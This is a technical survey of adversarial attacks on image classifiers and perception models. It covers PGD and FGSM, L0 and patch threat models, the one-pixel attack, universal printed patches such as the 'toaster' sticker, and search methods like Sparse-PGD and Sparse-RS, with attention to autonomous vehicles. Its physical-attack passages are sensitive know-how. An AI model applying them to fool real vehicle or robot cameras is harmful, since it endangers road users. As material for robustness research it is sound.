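# Sparse and patch adversarial attacks on vision systems, and the risk they pose to autonomous vehicles and robots

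## Adversarial images and how they are found

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a change to the input images of a machine-learning model, which an attacker computes to make the model return a wrong output. The change may be faint noise over the whole image, a handful of altered pixels, or a patch, which is one compact region filled with any pattern the attacker chooses. Patches matter most for machines that move, because an attacker can print one and leave it where a camera will pass. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists well-known cases, including vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane and stop signs that a model classified as speed limit signs.

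In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that a barely visible change to a photograph could make an image-recognition network return almost any label the researchers chose. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. The paper introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such images. The methods that grew out of this work assume faint noise across the whole image, and attacks that use a few pixels or a patch adapt these methods.

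### Images, models and loss

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, which most files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, and researchers treat it as a single point *x* in a space with that many dimensions.

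A classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, often millions of numbers. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the output is when the correct label is *y*. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 yields a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

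An attacker can use the same machinery with the roles exchanged. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker moves the image uphill:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation, ‖δ‖ is some measure of its size, and ε is the limit on that size. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen wrong label. The fixed-limit version became standard after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based both attack and defence on it.

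Without a limit on how much each pixel value may change, the problem is trivial. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The limit is a crude substitute for a judgement that a person would still give the altered image its old label. A clearly visible patch on a road sign can exceed any such limit while leaving the sign's meaning intact.

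### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the input values, an attacker can shift every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every shift pushes the score the same way. The total change is ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. If *m* is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the score moves by 0.004 with 100 values and by 5.9 with 150,528. A change of 5.9 is enough to take a two-class model from 95% confidence in the right answer to about 5%.

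Random noise has no such effect, since its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed against the network, about a sixteenth as strong as the noise, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting each pixel value by 0.25 raised that rate to 99% but left the digits legible.

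The number of dimensions seems to matter in real networks too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. They also found that real image classes violate the assumptions behind most proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. Whether geometry alone explains the effect of resolution remains an open question.

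### Projected gradient descent, step by step

For a linear model the best perturbation is a formula. For a deep network it takes a search. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM): compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and shift every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which is the projection. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself climbs.)

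A made-up camera with two pixels shows the difference. The model computes the score z = 4.1 + 30x₁ − 100x₁x₂ and converts it to a probability of "stop sign", 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The image is (0.50, 0.28), and the correct label is "stop sign". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.10, in steps of 0.06, so pixel 1 must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, and pixel 2 between 0.18 and 0.38.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score z | Probability of "stop sign" | Loss |
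|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.28 | 5.10 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.34 | 0.912 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.406 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.70 | 0.332 | 1.103 |

The loss rises when the score falls, so the attacker looks at the slopes of z. At the start, the slope along pixel 1 is 30 − 100 × 0.28 = 2, and along pixel 2 it is −100 × 0.50 = −50. Lowering pixel 1 and raising pixel 2 both reduce the score, so step 1 does both. At the new point, the slope along pixel 1 is 30 − 34 = −4, so the attacker now has to raise pixel 1. Step 2 also raises pixel 2 to 0.40, which is over its ceiling, and the projection returns it to 0.38. After step 3, the model gets the image wrong. In step 4, pixel 1 reaches 0.62, the projection returns it to 0.60, and the attack can't improve any further.

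FGSM would have used only the first gradient and jumped to (0.40, 0.38). The score there is 0.90, and the model still assigns "stop sign" a probability of 71%. FGSM is also weaker than PGD on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

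### Why the usual limits suit this search

The literature mostly uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε allows every value to change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Limiting it caps the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change in some pixels. Common limits for CIFAR-10, whose images hold 3,072 values, are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Under that L2 limit, an attacker who changed every value equally could shift each by only about 2.3/255.

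The L∞ limit defines a box around the original image, and the L2 limit defines a ball. Both are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed perturbations stays inside the set. The box is convex because if no entry of either perturbation exceeds ε in magnitude, no entry of their weighted average can. The ball is convex by the triangle inequality. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which defines another box. The overlap of convex sets is convex, so the allowed images still form a convex set.

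The L∞ and L2 limits each define a closed convex set of allowed perturbations, so every point outside the set has exactly one nearest point inside it for PGD to project onto. This projection takes little computation. For L∞, the attacker clips each value separately, as in the two-pixel example, and for L2, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂. Convexity also lets the attacker move between any two allowed perturbations in small steps without leaving the set. A limit on the number of changed pixels does not define a convex set, since the average of two one-pixel changes at different locations alters two pixels.

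Although the set is convex, a neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and PGD could stop on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended on peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They ran all their restarts inside L∞ boxes, so other kinds of limit need separate evidence.

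### What the attacker knows and wants

A claim about robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. PGD as described needs gradients through the attacked model. An attacker who can compute them is called white-box, and one who cannot is called black-box. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can access. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the model and reads its numerical outputs, while a decision-based attack returns only the final label. A transfer attack needs no queries, because the attacker runs a white-box attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that the result also fools the target.

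Adversarial images transfer better to some models than to others. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 images with an L∞ limit of 16/255 and ten gradient steps. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, another convolutional network (VGG-16) 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. That low rate doesn't show that the transformer is safe, because GRA, a method meant to make perturbations transfer better, raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the transformer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) likewise cautions that its own weak transfer results don't prove black-box security, because its experiments left out better surrogates and queries to the target.

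An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, such as mistaking a stop sign for anything else. A targeted attack must produce one particular output, such as a speed limit sign. PGD needs only a small change to become targeted. The attacker computes the loss for the desired label and adjusts the image to reduce it. Targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the increase, measured in the L2 norm, was modest and even smaller at higher resolution.

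### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. The two usually don't add up to 100%, because they are shares of different sets of images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues print the log of a small run in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended models. The model correctly classifies 46 of 50 images before the attack, which then fools it on 20 of those 46. Robust accuracy is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%, while ASR is 20 out of 46, or about 43%, if only the correctly classified images count as attacked.

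| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Robust accuracy | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| ASR among images first classified correctly | 20 of 46 | 43.5% |
| ASR among all images | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Error rate under attack | 24 of 50 | 48% |

Published work defines attack success rate (ASR) in more than one way. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the correctly classified images, while *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images. ASR equals one minus robust accuracy only if the model makes no errors before the attack, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. The choice of measure can change the impression a result gives. A poor model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 52% has the same robust accuracy as the model in the log, but its ASR among correctly classified images is only 13%. The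 two measures differ more for targeted attacks, because an image given a wrong label other than the attacker's target lowers robust accuracy but counts as a failed attack.

Any measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound, since a better attack might find errors that the one used missed. In the same RobustBench example, plain PGD left 58% of the images correctly classified, and a pair of stronger gradient attacks reduced that to 52%. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, at an L∞ limit of 8/255, includes larger corrections, such as a defended model that scored 18.5% under the benchmark's standard set of attacks but 7.4% when evaluators attacked it harder. On that leaderboard, an undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the best defended network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

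### Vision tasks beyond classification

Most of these figures come from classification, where the model gives one label to a whole image. Vehicles and robots also depend on other tasks. An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence, so an attacker can try to make it miss an object, mislabel one or report one that is not there. Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion from successive images, and its errors can accumulate along the route. Some driving models map images directly to a path for the vehicle to follow.

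For each of these, an attacker can replace the classification loss with one that suits the output and, where gradients are available, run PGD as before. Errors in a depth map or a planned path are a matter of degree, so researchers must decide how many metres of error count as a success before they can report an ASR.

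## Sparse perturbations and patches: what each attacker may change

The L∞ and L2 limits restrict how far pixel values may move. Sparse and patch attackers may instead give some pixels any colour but must leave the rest unchanged. They differ only in which pixels they may pick. A sparse attacker may pick any pixels up to a set number, while a patch attacker must pick whole rectangles.

### Masks

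A mask makes both rules exact. It is an array B of zeros and ones with one entry per pixel, where a 1 marks a pixel that the attacker may change. In the notation of Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, both attackers solve the same problem:

maximise L(θ, x + B ⊙ δ, y) over B and δ, subject to B being an allowed mask and every value of x + B ⊙ δ lying between 0 and 1.

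The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets the perturbation to zero wherever the mask is zero. The sparse attacker may use any mask with exactly *k* ones. We call *k* the L0 budget, after the L0 norm, which counts nonzero entries. Requiring exactly *k* ones rather than at most *k* does not restrict the attacker further, because a marked pixel may keep its old colour.

The patch attacker also has a kernel, a rectangle of *h* × *w* pixels. The ones in the mask must form *k*/(*h*·*w*) rectangles of that size, so *k* has to be a multiple of *h*·*w*. A budget of 224 pixels buys 56 patches of 2 × 2 or 14 patches of 4 × 4. With a 1 × 1 kernel, the patch attacker becomes the sparse attacker again. Here are two masks for a tiny image of 4 × 4 pixels:

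```
Sparse, k = 4        One 2 × 2 patch, k = 4
1 0 0 0              0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0              0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0              0 1 1 0
0 1 0 1              0 0 0 0
```

There are 1,820 masks of the first type and only 9 of the second.

Neither rule limits how much a pixel inside the mask can change. To give a pixel the colour *p*, the attacker sets δ to *p* − *x* at that point, so adding a perturbation and pasting in new content are equivalent on a single image. They differ across several images, because a pasted patch looks the same in each one, while the δ that produces it depends on the pixels it replaces.

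### Pixels, colour values and groups

Papers differ on whether *k* counts pixels or the three colour values in each pixel. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three values changes, which they consider more meaningful for images. This lets an attacker change up to 3*k* values, whereas a limit of *k* values lets the attacker change at most *k* pixels, by changing one value in each.

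Whether a limit counts pixels or individual colour values changes the results enough to make comparisons misleading. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tested the same attack under both rules on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist L1 perturbations. The classifier's error rate was 81.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels and 38.3% when it could change 24 values. The gap was smaller on an undefended ImageNet classifier (ResNet-50), where the error rate was 95.8% with 50 pixels and 88.8% with 50 values.

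Group sparsity is a single definition that covers changes to values, pixels and patches. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to regression, where statisticians wanted to keep or drop related variables together. A pixel is a group of three values, and a patch is a group of neighbouring pixels. Because groups may overlap, a patch can sit at any position instead of only on a fixed grid.

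Zhong and Liu define the group L0 norm of a perturbation as the smallest number of groups that covers every changed pixel. If the groups are 2 × 2 squares, three changed pixels in an L shape fit inside one square and have a norm of 1, while three pixels far apart have a norm of 3. A group can also be a row, a column or a star. Finding the smallest cover is hard when groups overlap, so Zhong and Liu instead count the groups the attacker selected, which is never less than the true norm. In their tests with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the true norm was above 95% of that count. Zhong and Liu therefore measure budgets in patches, while Nemcovsky and colleagues measure them in pixels, so two 10 × 10 patches are a budget of 2 for Zhong and Liu and 200 for Nemcovsky and colleagues.

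### Why an L1 limit does not guarantee sparsity

Many attacks use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, as a substitute for L0 because a limit on L1 defines a convex set and a limit on L0 does not.

L1 attacks also tend to produce sparse changes. A unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at any pixel value, so the attacker starts with the value where the loss has the steepest slope. The attacker pushes that value to the end of its range, 0 or 1, and then moves on to the next steepest. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated in *Mind the Box* that on a random image, the best single step with an L1 budget of ε changes somewhat more than 2ε values on average. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, so the step changes an average of a little over 24 of an image's 3,072 values.

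However, the limit doesn't guarantee this outcome. A budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, but also to shift 3,060 of the 3,072 values by 1/255 each, which alters nearly the whole image.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks still work when their changes are spread over many values. They took three L1 attacks and capped the change to any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median of 97% of the original success. On an ImageNet classifier, one attack method succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. At the same L1 norm, capping raised the median spread of the perturbations from 215 to 1,770, where spread is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm and equals *n* when *n*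 values change by the same amount. Results on defended models were mixed, and on two models trained against L∞ attacks, this attack method lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Because L1 attacks can often succeed with spread-out changes, an L1 result is weak evidence about an attacker who may change only *k* pixels.

### Every patch is also a sparse perturbation

A patch mask has at most *k* ones. If it has fewer because patches overlap, the attacker can mark extra pixels until there are *k*, and the result is an allowed sparse mask. The sparse attacker can therefore copy any patch attack with the same budget, so the best sparse attack raises the loss at least as much as the best patch attack.

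In most measurements, attacks with free pixels succeed more often than attacks with patches. Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier (Inception v3) and reached a 100% success rate with 128 or more free pixels. For the same total number of pixels (*k*), their 2 × 2 patches did about as well as the best earlier attack with free pixels, and their 4 × 4 patches did somewhat worse. The gap between free pixels and patches was wider on a ResNet-50 trained to resist attack. In the *Sparse-RS* experiments, an undefended ResNet-50 classified only 4.2% of images correctly after an attack with 50 free pixels. A single 20 × 20 patch, which has eight times as many pixels, fooled the same model 79.5% of the time under the same query limit.

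The guarantee applies to the best possible attacks, which a real search may not find. Zhong and Liu trained an ImageNet-100 classifier to withstand free-pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 86.2% on clean images, 61.2% under their strongest attack with 200 free pixels, and 10.0% under two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. Every successful patch attack is also a valid free-pixel attack, so the model's true robust accuracy at 200 free pixels can't be much above 10%. Their CIFAR-10 model shows the same reversal, with 61.7% accuracy under 20 free pixels and 46.7% under two 3 × 3 patches, which cover 18. Zhong and Liu attribute the poor patch results to training that did not include patches. That may be right, but the 61.2% figure still mostly reflects the free-pixel search's failure to find attacks that exist.

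### How many masks there are

The patch rule removes nearly all of the sparse attacker's choices of which pixels to change. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. An *h* × *w* patch fits at (225 − *h*) × (225 − *w*) positions, and the number of ways to place *n* identical patches is the number of ways to choose *n* of those positions.

| What the attacker may change | Pixels covered | Positions for one piece | Possible layouts |
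|---|---|---|---|
| 224 free pixels | 224 | 50,176 | about 10^622 |
| 56 patches of 2 × 2 | up to 224 | 49,729 | about 10^188 |
| 14 patches of 4 × 4 | up to 224 | 48,841 | about 10^55 |
| One patch of 14 × 16 | 224 | 44,099 | 44,099 |
| One patch of 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 30,625 | 30,625 |

The counts include layouts in which patches partly overlap, as the definition by Nemcovsky and colleagues allows, but not layouts in which two patches share the same position. Banning overlaps would remove roughly a fifth of the 2 × 2 layouts and a tenth of the 4 × 4 layouts, too few to change the rounded exponents. The 50 × 50 patch in the last row covers eleven times as many pixels as the other rows, so it is not a comparison at equal *k*. The table includes it because single patches of about this size are common in the literature.

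Joint optimisation, a search over positions and contents together, is hard. At a thousand images per second, a computer could try a finished 50 × 50 patch at every position in half a minute, but it could never try every arrangement of 14 small patches. The colours add far more possibilities, about 10^1618 for each set of 224 pixels with 256 levels per value, but they are easier to search because a colour can change in small steps along a gradient, whereas a mask entry is either 0 or 1. The best colours also depend on the positions, so an attacker who fixes one before searching for the other may miss the best combination.

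### The one-pixel attack

The smallest possible budget is *k* = 1, a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studied this case on CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels. Changing any one pixel to any colour gives about 17 billion possible altered images. The researchers searched these with an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the model's output probabilities. The search took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations per image on average.

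Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images they had classified correctly from the original CIFAR-10 test set. These rates are a better guide than the best-known ones, 64% to 73%, which counted images the networks had got wrong before the attack. The higher rates also came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle that includes blurred and rotated pictures and some with random bad pixels. On 150 ImageNet images, one pixel changed the label given by AlexNet, an older classifier, 16% of the time.

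Su and colleagues credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the earliest use of one-pixel changes, which were the starting point for an attack that altered about 30 pixels, or 3% of a small image. That attack succeeded on 98% of images. Changing a single pixel is enough for a sizeable minority of small images.

The one-pixel result is hard to explain as many tiny shifts adding up to a large one. In the earlier linear example, where the average weight is 0.01, changing one pixel over its full range would typically move the score by at most about 0.03, compared with 5.9 for tiny shifts across the whole image. Real networks must react much more strongly to some pixels than such a model would. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa, so a robustness score for one threat model does not carry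 over to the other.

### The universal patch

Su and colleagues wanted to change as little as possible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead designed a conspicuous sticker to work in almost any picture. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits them with the first adversarial patch attack and mentions LaVAN, a similar but digital-only attack from about the same time. Brown and colleagues point to earlier printed attacks, including glasses that fooled face recognition and stickers on stop signs. The glasses had to be designed for one person's face, and the stickers altered one particular object.

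A patch is universal if the attacker means it to work on many images, and image-specific if the attacker computes it for one. To make a universal patch *p*, Brown and colleagues used gradient steps on this problem:

maximise over *p* the average of log P(target label | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) over images *x*, positions *l* and transformations *t*.

The function A rotates and rescales the patch according to *t*, then pastes it over the image at position *l*. Each training step uses a new random image, position, angle and size, so the patch's effect can't depend on any particular one. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), in which an object is optimised for its average effect under random changes in viewing conditions. The attacker controls the content of a universal patch but not the mask, which is random.

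The best-known patch had "toaster" as its target label. Brown and colleagues trained it on five ImageNet classifiers together and printed it on an ordinary colour printer. One of the five, VGG-16, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, a picture of a real toaster of the same size was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier outputs only one label for a scene with several objects, and that the patch determines the label because it is a stronger signal than any real object. The printed patch also had some effect on a phone app that was not used in training, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

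Brown and colleagues note that their universal patch has to be much larger than a change made for one image at one position. Experiments by Croce and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much larger. Against VGG-16, image-specific patches of 40 × 40 pixels produced a chosen wrong label 72.7% of the time, and universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels did so 70.8% of the time. The universal patch therefore needed about 56% more area for a similar result. However, the attacker made it once, with 100,000 queries, and could then use it on new images without further queries. The image-specific attack could use up to 50,000 queries on every image.

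### Why the weaker attacker can be more dangerous

When both attackers can change *k* pixels, the patch attacker is weaker, but the sparse attacker usually needs access to the digital image after the camera has recorded it. Someone with that access to a vehicle or robot could probably do more harm by other means than by changing 50 pixels.

Scattered pixel changes are difficult to produce from outside the camera. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 224 pixels wide. At 10 metres, one pixel covers about 5 centimetres of the scene, so a 5-centimetre dot on a wall would fill one pixel if it lined up with the sensor. At 20 metres the dot would fill a quarter of a pixel and blend with the wall around it, and at 5 metres it would fill four pixels. A perturbation that depends on exact pixels would therefore stop working as the camera moved. A square poster half a metre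 wide would shrink from about 10 × 10 pixels at 10 metres to 5 × 5 at 20 metres, but it would still be a single region with a recognisable pattern. Some sparse changes can occur in the scene itself, such as the broken pixels on an LED screen that Zhong and Liu mention.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) lists properties that a patch needs outside the laboratory. It must work after printing, tolerate imprecise placement because a person puts it up by hand, and look realistic enough that passers-by take it for ordinary scrawl. Brown and colleagues were less concerned about a patch being noticed, since many systems run without anyone checking their inputs and people might take a strange sticker for art. Physical tests are needed to determine whether a given patch survives printing, distance and changing light.

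### Hard cases

Real attacks do not always match one of the two definitions, and the mismatch affects what a result means.

An adversarial frame is a border of freely chosen colours around a picture. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) made a universal frame that leaves the picture itself unchanged. If a frame lies outside the original image, the L0 norm of the change to the original pixels is zero. Croce and colleagues instead treat frames as a fixed set of pixels within the input. A frame two pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image covers 1,776 pixels, or 3.5%. It would count as a patch mask with a 2 × 2 kernel, since 444 such squares cover it exactly. But the attacker has only one layout available, so success depends entirely on the colours.

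Several stickers on one road sign are a patch attack with more than one patch, if the attacker can freely choose the colours inside each sticker. The definition by Nemcovsky and colleagues requires all the patches to have the same shape, so stickers of mixed sizes have to be described more broadly, as groups of pixels. The sign also limits where the stickers can go. If it fills 50 × 50 pixels of the image, a 4 × 4 sticker has 2,209 possible positions instead of the 48,841 available in the whole image. As the vehicle approaches, each sticker covers more pixels, so a single value of *k* describes only one frame of the video.

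A translucent film on the lens fits neither definition well. It blends its colour *c* with the scene, so a pixel becomes (1 − α)*x* + α*c*, where α is the film's opacity. At an opacity of 0.2, no value can change by more than 0.2, whatever colour the attacker picks. Because the marks are so close to the lens, they are out of focus and spread over many pixels. Croce and colleagues cite a camera-sticker attack among their physical examples of sparse attacks, but such a film is sparse only if its marks cover a small part of the image. Otherwise it resembles an L∞ attack with large, smooth blotches. The film also stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it.

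A pattern over a whole car is like a patch because the attacker can freely choose the colours within a compact region, but it is hardly sparse. A car that fills 120 × 80 pixels covers 19% of a 224 × 224 image. The car's outline and the camera's viewpoint determine the mask, so the attacker cannot choose it, and one painted pattern has to work for every outline the car can present. Evidence about small rectangular patches is of little use for judging this kind of attack, because the area and the range of views are both much larger.

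## Choosing which pixels to change

A sparse attacker has to choose *k* pixels and a colour for each. Once the pixels are fixed, PGD can find good colours, so choosing the pixels is the hard part. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the fewest changes that fool a model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore look for good answers without guaranteeing the best one, and some miss it far more often than others.

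### Why plain PGD fails

Under an L0 budget, PGD's projection keeps the *k* pixels that have changed most and restores all the others. Suppose *k* is 1 and the attacker has already raised pixel 1 by 0.5. The new gradient favours pixel 2, so the next step raises pixel 2 by 0.1, but the projection undoes this because pixel 1 has changed more. This repeats at every later step, so the attack never switches to pixel 2.

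This happens because of the shape of the set of allowed images. The set is made up of flat pieces, one for each choice of *k* pixels, and two pieces meet only at images where at least one of the chosen pixels still has its original colour. To swap one pixel for another in small steps, the attacker has to undo the first change before starting the second, and the loss usually drops along the way.

Larger steps could swap the chosen pixels at once, but the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large changes. Sparse attacks often track the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The model is wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose that raising a grey pixel by *v* changes the margin by −2*v* + 3*v*² for pixel 1 and by −0.5*v* for pixel 2. At *v* = 0 the slopes are −2 and −0.5, so ranking by gradient puts pixel 1 first, which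 is correct for a change of 8/255. For a full change of *v* = 1, pixel 2 is the better choice, because changing it lowers the margin by 0.5, while changing pixel 1 raises it by 1.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that the true change in the margin differs from the gradient's prediction by at most λ*C*/2, where *C* is the number of colour values in a pixel and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as that pixel's colour changes. As the pixel moves from its old colour to its new one, the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved. Summing the effect of this change along the path gives a maximum error of λ/2 times the squared length of the move, and that squared length cannot exceed *C*. For pixel 1 in the example, λ is 6 and *C* is 1, so the limit is 3. The actual error is also 3, because the predicted change is −2 and the true change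 is +1. If the pixel moved by only 8/255, the limit would be about 1,000 times smaller, but the predicted gain would be only 32 times smaller.

### Earlier methods

The first workaround was to replace L0 with L1. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) builds on an attack that treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image and moves the image to that boundary. The L1 version of that attack changed few values but pushed them out of range. It fooled VGG-16 on almost 100% of ImageNet images, but clipping the values to the range an image file can store reduced this to 13%. SparseFool instead changes one value at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the flat approximation of the boundary, and goes on to the next when a value reaches the end of its range.

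*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives the projection for L0 and names the resulting attack PGD0. For each pixel, the attack calculates how much closer the image stays to the result of the gradient step if that pixel may keep its new colour. It then keeps the changes to the *k* pixels with the largest gain. PGD0 relies on very large steps to change which pixels it selects. In later ImageNet tests of PGD0, Croce and colleagues used steps that moved colour values by 0.05 on average and the most sensitive values much further.

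The attack in *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds pixels with large gradients until the model errs, adjusting all the chosen pixels after each addition. It then tries removing them, starting with the smallest change, and restores any that the attack needs. On ImageNet it needed a median of 27 pixels, against 80.5 for SparseFool. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, objected that such a greedy method often gets stuck. Their attack penalizes every changed value. The penalty starts so high that no change is worthwhile and falls in stages, each starting from the previous stage's sparse solution. A cap on new changes per stage prevents a small drop in the penalty from adding too many at once. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, this method needed 75% fewer changes on average than the best earlier methods, at similar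 limits on the size of each change.

### Sparse-PGD: scores in place of a mask

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a score that can rise even while the pixel is unused, so it can catch up with the pixels already chosen. The attack also stores a colour change for every pixel in an array *p*. The *k* pixels with the highest scores get a 1 in the mask B and the rest get a 0. The attacked image is *x* + B ⊙ *p*, where *x* is the original image.

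At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It shifts the stored colours by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips them to the valid range. It then updates each pixel's score in the direction given by the image gradient times the stored colour change, scaled by the slope of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score therefore rises if the stored colour would increase the loss. Selecting the top *k* has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the scores usually doesn't change the mask, so Zhong and Liu leave that operation out when they compute gradients.

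The method has two versions, which differ in the pixels whose colours they update. The projected gradient updates only the *k* pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice but leaves the other pixels with out-of-date colours. The unprojected gradient multiplies each pixel's colour gradient by its squeezed score instead of by the mask's 0 or 1. Because this score is always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign, in practice every pixel in the image moves by the full step. A pixel that enters the mask later therefore already has a colour adjusted to the gradient.

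The order of the scores can also stop changing. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the model still gives the right label, Sparse-PGD draws new scores at random.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L∞ attacks, changing 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 9.0% with the projected gradient and 15.6% with the unprojected one. PGD0 reduced it to 25.2% and SparseFool to 52.6%, although SparseFool is at a disadvantage because it doesn't aim for a fixed budget. On a network trained to resist L2 attacks, the unprojected gradient did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 5.8%, compared with 6.3% for the projected one. Zhong and Liu recommend running both.

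### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It starts with *k* random pixels and sets each to a random corner of the colour cube, one of the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of the chosen pixels for random others, gives the new ones random corner colours, and queries the model. It keeps the new set if the attacker's loss improves and otherwise goes back to the old one.

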